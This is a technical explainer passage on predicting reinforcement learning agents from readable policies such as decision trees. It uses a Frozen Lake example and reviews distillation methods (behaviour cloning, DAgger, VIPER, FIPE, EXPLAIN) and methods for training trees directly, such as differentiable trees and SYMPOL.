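# Predicting reinforcement learning agents from interpretable policies

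## What it means to predict an agent from a readable policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The agent acts in a real or simulated world called the environment. Engineers have used the method to control robots and to play Go, Dota and Atari games. A trained agent usually chooses its actions with a neural network, a calculation with thousands of adjustable numbers or more, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers what the agent will do next. Researchers therefore also describe the agent's behaviour in forms that a person can follow, such as a decision tree or a short program, and try to use these to predict what it will do.

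### The basic terms in a small example

Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* documents a common practice task for reinforcement learning. An agent has to cross a frozen lake of sixteen squares, from the top left corner to the bottom right, without entering a hole. The squares have numbers, starting from 0:

```
 0 start    1          2          3
 4          5 hole     6          7 hole
 8          9         10         11 hole
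12 hole    13         14         15 goal
```

At every step the agent observes its state, which is the number of the square it is on. It then takes one of four actions: left, down, right or up. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. A run ends at the goal, in a hole, or after 100 steps.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on the state it observes. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* distinguishes deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state, from stochastic policies, which give each action a probability in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the return is the total reward collected over it. Many algorithms give later rewards less weight, but the plain sum is enough for the lake.

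A decision tree is a policy in the form of questions about the state, with an action at the end of each line of answers. This one has three rules:

1. On squares 0 to 7, the top two rows, move down.
2. Otherwise, on square 10, move down.
3. Otherwise, move right.

If the ice is not slippery, an agent with this policy visits squares 0, 4, 8, 9, 10, 14 and 15. Its actions are down, down, right, right, down, right, and its return is 1.

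Now suppose the agent on the lake actually runs on a trained neural network, and somebody built the tree to imitate it. The network is the original policy, whose behaviour people want to predict, and the tree is a surrogate.

### Predicting, explaining and simulating

Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, define predictability as the degree to which a human can consistently predict a model's result. They take the definition from Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*. In their slides, Kim and colleagues also require efficiency, saying that a user should predict the results "correctly and efficiently". Efficiency matters because a person with enough time could work through a small neural network by hand.

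The definition also comes from a setting without agents. In the pilot study by Kim and colleagues, three people each answered 21 questions, assigning new images to one of two groups. The "result" was a group label. For an agent, the result could be one action or a whole run, so anyone who reports that a policy is predictable has to say what the person was predicting.

Mern and colleagues define explainability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. They credit this definition to Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller took it from Biran and Cotton and used it to define "interpretability". Mern and colleagues call a model interpretable if it is either explainable or predictable, which makes it easy to confuse the two qualities.

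In the lake example, a reader can predict a move without being able to explain it. Rule 2 is enough to predict that the agent will move down from square 10, but it does not mention the hole on square 11, which is presumably why a trained agent turns there. Miller treats a why-question as one about alternatives, such as whether the agent would still have turned if the hole had been elsewhere, and the tree doesn't show that. Conversely, somebody who knows only that the agent's objective is to reach the goal quickly and avoid holes can explain its route afterwards, but cannot predict which route it will take, because three routes of six moves meet that objective equally well.

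In research on planning robots, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call a plan explicable if it fits what an observer expects given the goal, and predictable if, once the plan has begun, few ways of completing it remain. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) likewise defines predictability as a person's ability to foresee how behaviour will continue. By these definitions, all three routes across the lake are explicable, but none is predictable before the start. A first move to the right leaves one short route, and a first move down leaves two. The observer in these papers watches the agent without a written policy. A readable policy should let the observer work out the agent's route before it starts.

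The third term is simulatability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which concerns supervised learning rather than agents, Lipton (2016) defines it by whether a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton distinguishes tracing one decision from understanding the whole model, because the two can differ greatly in difficulty. A balanced decision tree with 1,023 questions needs only ten of them for any one decision, yet few people could hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore argues that trees are not inherently readable, since a deep tree can be harder to understand than a compact neural network.

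*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) applies both senses to agents. It uses the time a computer needs to calculate an action as a proxy for the effort of tracing that action, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. One of its examples is a complete policy for Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The policy computes three weighted sums of the car's position and velocity, one for each action, and takes the action with the largest sum. At position −0.5, near the valley floor, with a velocity of −0.02, the sums are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, and the car pushes left. With a velocity of +0.02, they are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, and it pushes right. Anyone with a calculator can trace these choices, but it takes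 more work to see that near the valley floor the policy mostly pushes the car the way it is already rolling.

A surrogate policy can be very easy to read and still give wrong predictions about the agent, because simulatability depends only on the policy and its reader, while predictability also depends on the agent.

### What there is to predict

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a general form for prediction targets. They look for the probability distribution

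$$P\big(f(H_{t:T}) \mid S_t, A_t\big)$$

where $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the current state and action, $H_{t:T}$ is the trajectory from now until the end of the run, with its rewards, and $f$ picks out whatever the observer cares about. Four choices cover most of the research on readable policies.

- The next action. The reader needs the state and one pass through the policy: on square 9, the tree gives "right".
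- A sequence of actions. Chung and colleagues predict the next five, and count a forecast as correct only if all five are right.
- An event within a given number of steps. If $g$ equals 1 whenever the event happens and 0 otherwise, the target is the probability that $g$ equals 1 at least once in the next $L$ steps. Their example is a self-driving car that runs a red light within a minute.
- The return. This is one number for the whole run, and it contains no information about the route.

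A forecast can be right on one of these and wrong on another. Suppose the network agrees with the tree everywhere except on square 9, where it moves down. On firm ice the agent then goes through square 13, and the tree's forecast of its six actions is wrong at the fourth. The agent still reaches the goal in six moves with a return of 1, so the forecasts of that event and of the return are correct. Equal returns are therefore weak evidence that two policies act alike.

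### Where a prediction can fail

A person who uses the tree to predict the network relies on the tree matching the network and on reading the tree correctly. To predict anything beyond the next action, they also need to know how the environment will respond. Any one of these three conditions can fail while the other two hold.

A careful reader can mispredict the agent only because the surrogate differs from the original policy. On square 1 the tree gives "down", which leads straight into a hole. Suppose that the network moves right there, towards a safe route along the top. If somebody places the agent on square 1 and asks for its next action, the reader will answer "down" and be wrong. Ordinary runs on firm ice would never expose this fault, since the agent does not pass through square 1. Action agreement (the share of tested states in which both policies choose the same action) would be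 100% on the squares it does visit.

A reader can mispredict the agent even with a perfect surrogate. For example, if the tree and the network agree on every square and the agent stands on square 9, a reader who counts the squares from 1 instead of 0 takes this for square 10, applies rule 2 and predicts "down", but both policies move right. A tree with hundreds of rules leaves much more room for such mistakes than a tree with three. Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019) tested users' ability to run a model on a given input in a study with 1,000 participants.

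The remaining source of error is the environment, and on the lake this error is large. The ice is slippery by default, so the agent moves in the intended direction or in either perpendicular direction with probability 1/3 each, according to the Farama Foundation. Suppose again that the tree matches the network exactly and that the reader makes no mistakes. The first action is "down", as predicted, but the agent may then move down to square 4, slip right to square 1, or slip left against the edge and stay on square 0.

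The formula that OpenAI gives for the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ shows why the tree cannot help with this:

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\rho_0(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in state $s_0$, the factors $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ describe the agent's choices, and the factors $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ describe how the environment responds. A readable policy supplies the $\pi$ factors, but no policy contains the $P$ factors.

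For the planned route across the lake, every choice factor is 1 and every world factor is 1/3, so the agent follows that exact route with probability 1/729. It can also slip onto one of the other two short routes, which raises its chance of reaching the goal within six moves to 3/729. On firm ice, the agent always reached the goal in six moves. Slipping lowers the expected return from 1 to about 0.04. A reader who sees the agent's current square can still predict its next action without error.

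These figures can be calculated only because the documentation gives the odds of slipping. Chung and colleagues note that, in general, even full access to a policy does not give the distribution of future actions, because the future states are unknown. A perfect model of the environment would make the calculation exact, but they consider it impractical to assume one in most settings. When they deliberately made their learned models of the environment inaccurate, forecasts of the agent's actions generally got worse.

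Slippery ice also sends the agent to square 1 on its first move in a third of all runs. The surrogate's error at that square, which did not affect predictions on firm ice, now makes some of them wrong.

In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) treat predictability as a property of the behaviour itself. They measure it by the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per step about the agent's next state over an endless run. On firm ice, that uncertainty is zero for an agent with the three-rule tree. On slippery ice, the first move has three equally likely outcomes, so its uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Their method trains agents to give up some reward for a lower entropy rate. A delivery robot that takes the same corridor every day would score well on this measure even if its network were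 unreadable, and writing its policy as a tree would not change the score. For Mern and colleagues, predictability depends on what a person can foresee when given the representation of the policy.

### When the readable policy is the agent

The tree discussed so far is a copy of the agent's policy. A tree can also be the policy the agent runs, in which case there is no original for it to differ from. Researchers do not always make clear which of the two they mean by an interpretable policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) separates them. Among more than 250 papers, it lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque one. The first figure slightly overstates the work on the direct approach, since 20 of the 54 concern policies divided into subtasks, and only 12 of those 20 focus on readability. Surrogates are more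 common for decision trees, with 17 works against 10 on trees learned directly, and for programs, with five against three.

The same tree can also replace the network and run the agent itself. Kohler and colleagues train small policies to copy the actions of neural networks, a process known as distillation, then let the small policies act and record their returns. Once a copy runs the agent, its differences from the network no longer cause false predictions, though they may still change how well the agent performs. The reader can still misread the policy, and the slippery ice still makes the agent's movements uncertain.

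When the network runs the agent on the lake, a reader of the tree wrongly predicts that the agent will step from square 1 into the hole. If the tree runs the agent instead, that prediction is correct, but the agent now chooses to step into the hole.

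## Extracting a decision tree from a trained agent

On square 1, the three-rule tree for the frozen lake chooses "down", which leads into a hole, although the network it imitates moves right. The simplest way to build a surrogate produces this fault.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning turns distillation into ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. It takes three steps:

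1. Run the trained agent and let it choose its own actions.
2. Record every state it visits, with the action it takes there.
3. Fit a decision tree that gives the recorded action in as many of the recorded states as possible.

The usual algorithm for the last step is CART (classification and regression trees). It tries every question of the form "is this number at most x?", keeps the one that best separates the actions, and repeats the search within each resulting group. It stops when each group contains a single action or the tree reaches a size limit.

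On firm ice, one run of the network gives six records: down on squares 0, 4 and 10, and right on squares 8, 9 and 14. CART splits the squares after 6, 9 and 12, producing a tree that moves down on squares 0 to 6, right on 7 to 9, down on 10 to 12 and right from 13 onwards. This tree reproduces all six records and matches the three-rule tree except on the holes, where a run is already over. It also predicts "down" on square 1, which is not in the records, because the network moved down on squares 0 and 4 and no record between them has a different move.

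In harder tasks the copy makes mistakes along the way, and a mistake can take it to states that the records do not contain. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the run. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, demonstrated the problem with a racing game. They trained a simple steering rule on laps by a human driver, and adding more laps did not reduce how often it fell off the track, because the laps were too similar to teach it how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., their expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so a copy that ended up right beside one often stayed stuck there.

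This drift matters less to someone who only wants to predict the network's next action during an ordinary run, because the network is then in control and visits the kind of states that the records cover. Drift becomes a problem when someone follows the tree for many steps to forecast a whole run, or when the tree replaces the network as the agent.

### DAgger: labelling the states that the tree visits

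Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). It starts with behaviour cloning and then lets the copy act. For each state the copy visits, DAgger records the action the expert would have taken. It adds these records to the earlier ones and fits a new copy to them all. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the copy that does best in validation. In the racing game, after 15 rounds of one lap each, the steering rule never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger's copy travelled about 3,000 units per stage, where stages were roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

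The method needs an expert who can label any state on request. This is tedious for a human driver, but a trained network can do it automatically.

On slippery ice, DAgger would correct the lake tree's error, because some runs slip to square 1 and the next tree learns the network's action there. On firm ice, no run reaches that square, so the error would remain after any number of rounds unless somebody deliberately started a run there. DAgger covers only the states that the copy reaches, which may leave out a state that a reader wants to ask about.

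### VIPER: weighting the states by what is at stake

DAgger treats all disagreements as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that it therefore builds much larger trees than necessary. Their algorithm, VIPER, also uses the network's estimates of what each action is worth. Two quantities carry this information:

- $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the original policy afterwards.
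- $V(s)$ is the return to expect from following the original policy from state $s$ onwards.

VIPER gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the return that the worst possible action would forfeit. The full algorithm runs for $N$ rounds with $M$ runs in each:

1. Start with an empty dataset and put the original policy in control.
2. Carry out $M$ runs with the policy in control. Record every state visited, with the action that the original policy would take there.
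3. Add these records to the dataset.
4. Draw a training set from the dataset, choosing each record with probability proportional to $w(s)$.
5. Fit a tree to the training set with CART.
6. Put the new tree in control and return to step 2, until there are $N$ trees.
7. Keep the tree that does best in cross-validation.

Suppose a cart can steer left or right. On open ground the two actions have values of 10 and 9.8. The network takes the better one, so $V(s)$ is 10 and the weight is 0.2. At a cliff edge the values are 10 and −90, and the weight is 100. VIPER is therefore 500 times as likely to draw a given record from the cliff edge as one from open ground.

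Some networks learn only a probability for each action and have no $Q$ values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability instead. This substitution treats the network's confidence as a measure of how much is at stake, which may not hold for an agent that has learned to give one action a high probability even when a mistake would matter little.

VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's. On the Atari game Pong, with the state given as the positions and motion of the ball and paddle, VIPER reached the perfect score of 21 with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. In cart-pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright while moving right, a VIPER tree with a single question earned the maximum reward of 200. Robot control was harder. The tree for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757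 nodes and still earned slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189). *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the algorithm to groups of agents. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible performance for their size.

### What the weighting costs someone who wants to predict

A small tree cannot always match the network in every state, so VIPER's weighting protects return by giving up agreement in states where the agent is nearly indifferent between actions. Suppose the cart's tree has room for one more question, which could correct either 900 records from open ground or two from the cliff edge. The open-ground records have a total weight of 180 and the cliff-edge records 200, so VIPER corrects the cliff-edge records. That is the right choice for keeping the cart on the cliff and for forecasting whether it stays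 there, but a reader who uses the tree to predict the network's next action will be wrong on 900 records instead of two.

Bastani and colleagues prove that a surrogate can copy nearly all of a policy's actions and still forfeit far more return than one that copies almost none. In one version of their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has 30 steps. One cell before the left end, a side exit leads to a reward of 30. The right end gives a reward of 29.5, and the left end gives nothing. Under the original policy, the agent walks left and takes the side exit. A surrogate that always moves left matches every step except that last turn, and it earns nothing. A surrogate that always moves right disagrees with the original policy almost everywhere but earns 29.5.

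The theorem concerns the return lost through the surrogate's chosen action, whereas VIPER's weight uses the worst action available. In the corridor, trying to leave through a wall ends the run with zero return, so almost every cell has the same weight and VIPER would act much like DAgger. More generally, a single disastrous action gives a state a high weight even if the network values all the others equally.

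Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods such as VIPER pursue reward, although a surrogate that is meant to explain an agent should match it. A tree that matched the network in every state would have no loss under VIPER either, so the objection applies only where the tree falls short. Their method, FIPE, scores a surrogate by its return minus a penalty,

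$$\eta\,\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2,$$

where $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the probabilities that the original policy and the surrogate give to an action, and $\eta$ sets the price of a mismatch. In practice FIPE uses this score to choose between trees: after each round it keeps the new tree only if the tree scores higher than the old one.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with either three or eight marines on each side. They also applied FIPE to two other types of model, nearest neighbours and support vector machines.

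| Surrogate | Agreement, 3 marines | Win rate, 3 marines | Agreement, 8 marines | Win rate, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 0.717 | 0.772 | 0.767 | 0.228 |
| VIPER tree | 0.660 | 0.778 | 0.765 | 0.007 |
| FIPE tree | 0.893 | 0.877 | 0.791 | 0.240 |
| FIPE nearest neighbours | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.774 | 0.643 |
| FIPE support vector machine | 0.903 | 0.862 | 0.769 | 0.788 |

With three marines, the FIPE tree agreed with the network far more often than the VIPER tree and also won more battles, so its higher fidelity did not reduce its performance. With eight marines, the VIPER tree and the support vector machine agreed with the network almost equally often, but the VIPER tree won fewer than 1% of its battles while the support vector machine won 79%. Liu and colleagues think VIPER failed to preserve return here because it discards too many useful records when the stakes look similar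 across states.

### Comparing the methods across tasks

Kohler and colleagues compared the imitation methods on a much wider range of tasks than StarCraft II alone. They implemented all three as one program, which is behaviour cloning with a single round, DAgger with several rounds, and Q-DAgger when VIPER's weights are added. Q-DAgger is the general method from which Bastani and colleagues derived VIPER. Kohler and colleagues used the program to distil roughly 40,000 policies: about 35,000 on simple control tasks, 5,000 on simulated robots and 400 on Atari games. The surrogates were linear rules, two kinds of decision tree and small neural networks. They scored each surrogate on a scale from the return of an agent acting at random to that of the original network.

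DAgger clearly beat behaviour cloning on the control tasks and the robots, and Q-DAgger did best on the Atari games. Distilled policies almost always matched the network on the simple control tasks, but on the robots and Atari games even the best method fell short of the network on average. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that distilled trees can perform poorly when no tree approximates the network well.

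Even with 40,000 policies, the study supports only a limited conclusion. Kohler and colleagues did not run behaviour cloning on the Atari games, or Q-DAgger on the robots, because Q-DAgger cannot handle the robots' continuous actions. On Atari, they therefore compared Q-DAgger only with DAgger, with five repetitions of each. They also compared the methods by return, so the study does not establish which one gives a reader the most accurate predictions.

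### EXPLAIN: working from a fixed set of runs

DAgger and VIPER need access to the environment and to a network that can label new states. Sometimes only a log of past runs exists. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, designed their algorithm EXPLAIN for this case. It uses the advantage $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the original policy would do. They start from a lower bound on the difference in return between a surrogate $\pi_I$ and the original policy $\pi_E$:

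$$J(\pi_I) - J(\pi_E) \;\ge\; \mathbb{A} \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\lVert \pi_I-\pi_E\rVert_\infty^2$$

$J$ is the expected return, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. $\mathbb{A}$ is the advantage of the surrogate's actions, averaged over the states that the original policy visits. It is negative if the surrogate tends to choose worse actions. The last part of the formula is a penalty that grows with the largest difference between the two policies in any state.

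As a guarantee, the bound is very weak. At the common setting $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of the distance is 495,000, while the return cannot exceed 100 if each reward is at most 1. The bound becomes empty once the distance passes about 0.014. Its value is in suggesting what to optimise, and EXPLAIN turns it into a procedure:

1. Run the original policy and store each state, the action taken and the $Q$ value of every action.
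2. Start with a linear policy that computes a weighted sum of the state's features for each action and converts the sums into probabilities.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the average advantage and, at the same time, to reduce the squared difference between the two policies' probabilities.
4. Repeat step 3 on the same data for a set number of rounds.

The user chooses a number $\eta$ that sets the weight of the difference relative to the advantage. A smaller $\eta$ makes the surrogate less of a copy and more of a good linear policy in its own right. EXPLAIN also trains only on states from the original policy's runs, so the surrogate can't learn from the data how to recover after it drifts.

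Dispoto and colleagues tested EXPLAIN on a pendulum task with 100 numbered actions, many of which apply the same force. With three, five or ten recorded runs, using the advantage gave a higher and less variable average return than imitation alone. In Mountain Car, where small errors do little harm, imitation alone was sufficient. They also distilled an agent that trades a financial asset. Its surrogate buys if the best buying offers are for a larger quantity than the best selling offers, and otherwise sells. A trader could apply this single comparison in a second, but the reported results cover only returns and profits, not how often the agent itself follows the rule.

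### Trees distilled in 2026

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network to reconnect lines and equipment in a simulated power grid with 14 substations and 219 possible actions. To build a decision tree from the network, they recorded only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, so that the tree's splits would not be used on calm periods. For each state, they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities. The resulting tree has 100 leaves.

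In 78.3% of the test states, the tree's action was the network's most probable one, and in 99.9% it was among the top three. The tree also outperformed the network, earning 23.3% more reward and keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 37 for the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning and that it sometimes picked a poor action at random, which the tree avoids by having one fixed action per state.

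The tree is the better controller, but an operator should be careful about using it to predict the network. A forecast based on the tree's own runs would put the network's chance of lasting three weeks at 59%, when the network achieved only 37%. The 78.3% figure also overstates how well the tree predicts the network if the network continues to draw its actions at random, because it will not always take its most probable one. The network responds mainly to the load on the lines, while the tree responds mainly to which equipment is connected where. If the same connections occur under unfamiliar loads, the tree may therefore stop matching the network without any visible sign.

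Other recent papers differ in how large a tree they allow and how they evaluate it. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits each agent's tree to 100,000 records, and a tree of depth 15 has about 1,800 questions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) limits the depth to seven and evaluates the tree mainly by whether the agent it controls can stay balanced for 1,000 steps. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches from a distilled tree and measures performance after each cut. Someone who wants to predict the network would also need to know how often the tree chooses the same action as the network after each cut. *ReShap* (2026) reports action agreement for tree, linear and logistic surrogates.

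### Agents that remember

So far, each tree has received the same information that the agent uses to choose its action. Some agents also use earlier observations, and a tree given only the current observation cannot reliably predict what these agents will do.

Suppose a doctor treats a patient whenever at least one of the last three tests was positive. If the results at four visits are positive, negative, negative and negative, the doctor treats at the first three visits and stops at the fourth. A tree whose only input is today's test must give the same answer at the last three visits, so it gets at least one of them wrong. More data, DAgger's labels or a larger tree would not help, because the input would still lack the earlier results. Giving the tree the last three results would solve this case, but usually nobody knows in advance how far back an agent's memory reaches.

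*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) used this treatment rule to test trees with memory. The method copies doctors' decisions rather than those of trained agents, but the problem is the same. At each visit, the tree receives the new observation and a numerical summary of the patient's history. The leaf it reaches supplies an action, an updated summary for the next visit and a forecast of the next observation. The tree's questions are soft, meaning that each one gives a probability of taking either branch, and a question may combine several measurements. To make the tree readable, POETREE keeps only the most important measurement in each question, so the tree a person reads can differ slightly from the one that makes the predictions.

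On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, POETREE's predictions scored 0.99 on the artificial treatment rule. On real records of antibiotic prescriptions in intensive care, POETREE scored 0.68, against 0.50 for a tree without memory. On decisions to order brain scans, it scored 0.62, against 0.53. Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand the brain scan models. They gave the tree without memory 9.3 out of ten and POETREE 8.3, so the model they found easiest to understand was barely better than chance at predicting the decisions.

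Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) make a policy's memory readable in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*. They start from a finite-state controller, a policy with a small number of memory nodes. The agent is always in one node, which determines how it responds to what it observes. Azeem and colleagues replace the large tables inside each node with two decision trees, one that chooses the action and one that chooses the next node.

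The main example is a mouse in a maze that can sense only which directions are open, so several cells look alike to it. In the starting node, the mouse moves left on any cell of the type marked yellow. When it reaches a green or white cell, it switches to the other node, and from then on it moves right on yellow cells. Seeing the mouse on a yellow cell is therefore not enough to predict its move, but someone who has followed it from the start knows which node it is in and can read the move from the tree.

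These trees match the controller exactly because the algorithm keeps adding questions until no error remains. On one set of test problems, the trees for switching between nodes were on average 13.5 times smaller than the original tables, and the trees for choosing actions were 1.7 times smaller. The exact match requires a policy that is already a finite-state controller, and in these tests the controllers came from planning and verification software. For a neural network with memory, someone would first have to extract a controller, which could introduce errors.

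Even correct rules do not always make the behaviour obvious. In another example, a rover crosses a slippery grid with limited fuel. Under the rules in its trees, it goes south, then east, then north until it meets a wall, and then west until it meets a wall. A reader can predict each move from these rules, but Azeem and colleagues had to work out by hand that the rover kept circling back to its starting corner to refuel until it happened to reach the next fuel station.

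## Training a decision tree as the agent's own policy

A tree can also learn by trial and error, without copying a network. If each leaf (the end of a sequence of answers) names a single action, a reader who knows the state can work out the next action exactly. A small tree may earn a lower return, because it cannot express every policy that a network can. If engineers let the tree grow until it performs well, it may become large.

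Such trees are hard to train. Networks learn by gradient methods, which calculate how a slight change to each adjustable number would affect the result, then move all the numbers in the direction that helps. This doesn't work for a question such as "is the pole leaning more than 2° to the right?", because moving the threshold to 2.001° leaves the answer the same in almost every state and changes the action abruptly in the few others.

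### Differentiable decision trees

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, soften the tree while it trains. They replace each yes-or-no question with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1:

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\beta^\top x-\phi)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of measurements that make up the state, $\beta$ gives each measurement a weight, $\phi$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ sets how steep the curve is. The state goes down both branches, with weight $\mu$ on "yes" and $1-\mu$ on "no". Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the policy is the weighted average of all the leaves. The policy now changes smoothly with every parameter, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can adjust the parameters.

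A soft tree is hard to read, since each question mixes all the measurements and every leaf contributes to every action. After training, Silva and colleagues therefore convert it into an ordinary tree:

1. In each question, keep only the measurement with the largest weight.
2. Divide the threshold by that weight.
3. Answer the question with yes or no.
4. In each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

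This can change what the agent does. Suppose a cart-pole tree has one question, about the pole's angle in degrees and its angular velocity in degrees per second, both positive to the right. Training has produced a weight of 0.5 for the angle and 0.4 for the angular velocity, a threshold of 1 and a steepness of 0.5. The "yes" leaf pushes the cart right with probability 0.9, and the "no" leaf with probability 0.2. The pole now leans 4° to the right but is swinging back to the left at 10° per second.

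- In the soft tree, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2. Subtracting the threshold gives −3, multiplying by the steepness gives −1.5, and the sigmoid turns this into 0.18. The probability of pushing right is 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.82 × 0.2 = 0.33, so the agent pushes left two times out of three.
- The hard tree keeps only the angle, with a threshold of 1 / 0.5 = 2°. Since 4° is more than 2°, the answer is yes and the agent always pushes right.

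Converting the soft tree to a hard tree discarded the velocity, which was the reason for pushing left. If the soft tree runs the agent, someone reading the hard tree will mispredict the agent's action in this state two times out of three.

In a task with three actions, converting a soft tree to a hard one can remove an action. Suppose one leaf gives "left" 0.55 and "wait" 0.45, while the other gives "right" 0.55 and "wait" 0.45. In a state where the soft tree weights the two leaves equally, it waits with probability 0.45 and moves left or right with probability 0.275 each. The hard tree never waits, because it takes only the most probable action at each leaf.

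If engineers run the hard tree instead of the soft one, the return may suffer, because that is not the policy they trained. Silva and colleagues measured average returns for the best agent of each kind:

| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Hard tree after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 |
| Lunar lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 |
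| Finding and fighting enemies in StarCraft II | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

The soft trees did at least as well as the networks on every task, so the drop in performance on lunar lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft gently, came from the conversion. Trees fitted to the recorded actions of the best agents still did worse than the converted trees, scoring 66.3 on cart-pole and −280.9 on lunar lander.

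Marton, Grams and colleagues (2025) later found a much larger loss on cart-pole. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, converting their soft trees reduced the average return from 500 to 128. They averaged over five training runs, whereas Silva and colleagues reported their best agents, which may explain part of the difference. On the pendulum task, where the agent swings up a hanging rod and balances it, the return fell from −295 to −1,343.

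### Keeping the tree hard during training

In Marton and colleagues' own method, SYMPOL, each question in the tree uses one measurement and gets a yes-or-no answer throughout training. To obtain a gradient anyway, SYMPOL calculates the sigmoid of the difference between the measurement and the threshold and rounds it to 0 or 1, but ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient. With an angle of 4° and a threshold of 2°, for example, the sigmoid is 0.88. The agent acts on the rounded value, 1, while the algorithm uses the sigmoid's slope at that point, about 0.1, to calculate how to move the threshold.

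The slope belongs to a slightly different function from the one the agent runs, and changing the question at the top of the tree can send most states down another path. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. It also uses a neural network to estimate how good each state is, but only during training, so someone reading the tree can ignore it.

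SYMPOL's trees could have up to 255 nodes, counting questions and leaves. After the removal of redundant branches they had 50.5 on average, compared with 60.3 for distilled trees limited to a depth of five and 291.6 for those limited to eight. To measure the loss from conversion, Marton and colleagues compared each policy's return at the end of training with the return of the tree that a person would read:

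| Method | Cart-pole | Lunar lander | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, then converted | 500 → 128 | −91 → −221 | −295 → −1,343 |
| Network, then distilled (depth 8) | 500 → 476 | 256 → −150 | −169 → −854 |
| SYMPOL | 500 → 500 | −9 → −57 | −305 → −323 |

SYMPOL has no conversion step, so its small drops in score reflect differences between test runs. On cart-pole, however, the distilled tree scored only 24 points below the original network, and its score was close to SYMPOL's. This suggests that the benefit of direct training depends heavily on the task.

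Marton and colleagues predicted an agent's failure by reading one of SYMPOL's trees before testing it. The agent had to cross a small grid with lava in it, and during training the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree made the agent follow the wall by keeping an empty square on its left, and stopped it from stepping into lava. The agent had not learned to look for the goal, so they predicted that it would fail if the goal moved, and it got stuck in tests with new positions. Networks trained on the same grid failed too, but nobody could have predicted that by reading their weights. After retraining with random positions, SYMPOL produced a tree that recognised the goal and solved the new grids.

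*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a 2026 thesis, includes SYMPOL as a chapter and again reports training without loss from conversion. The thesis draws on the same work, so it is not independent confirmation.

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid differentiating the tree at all. Their algorithm, decision tree policy optimization (DTPO), builds a new tree in every round:

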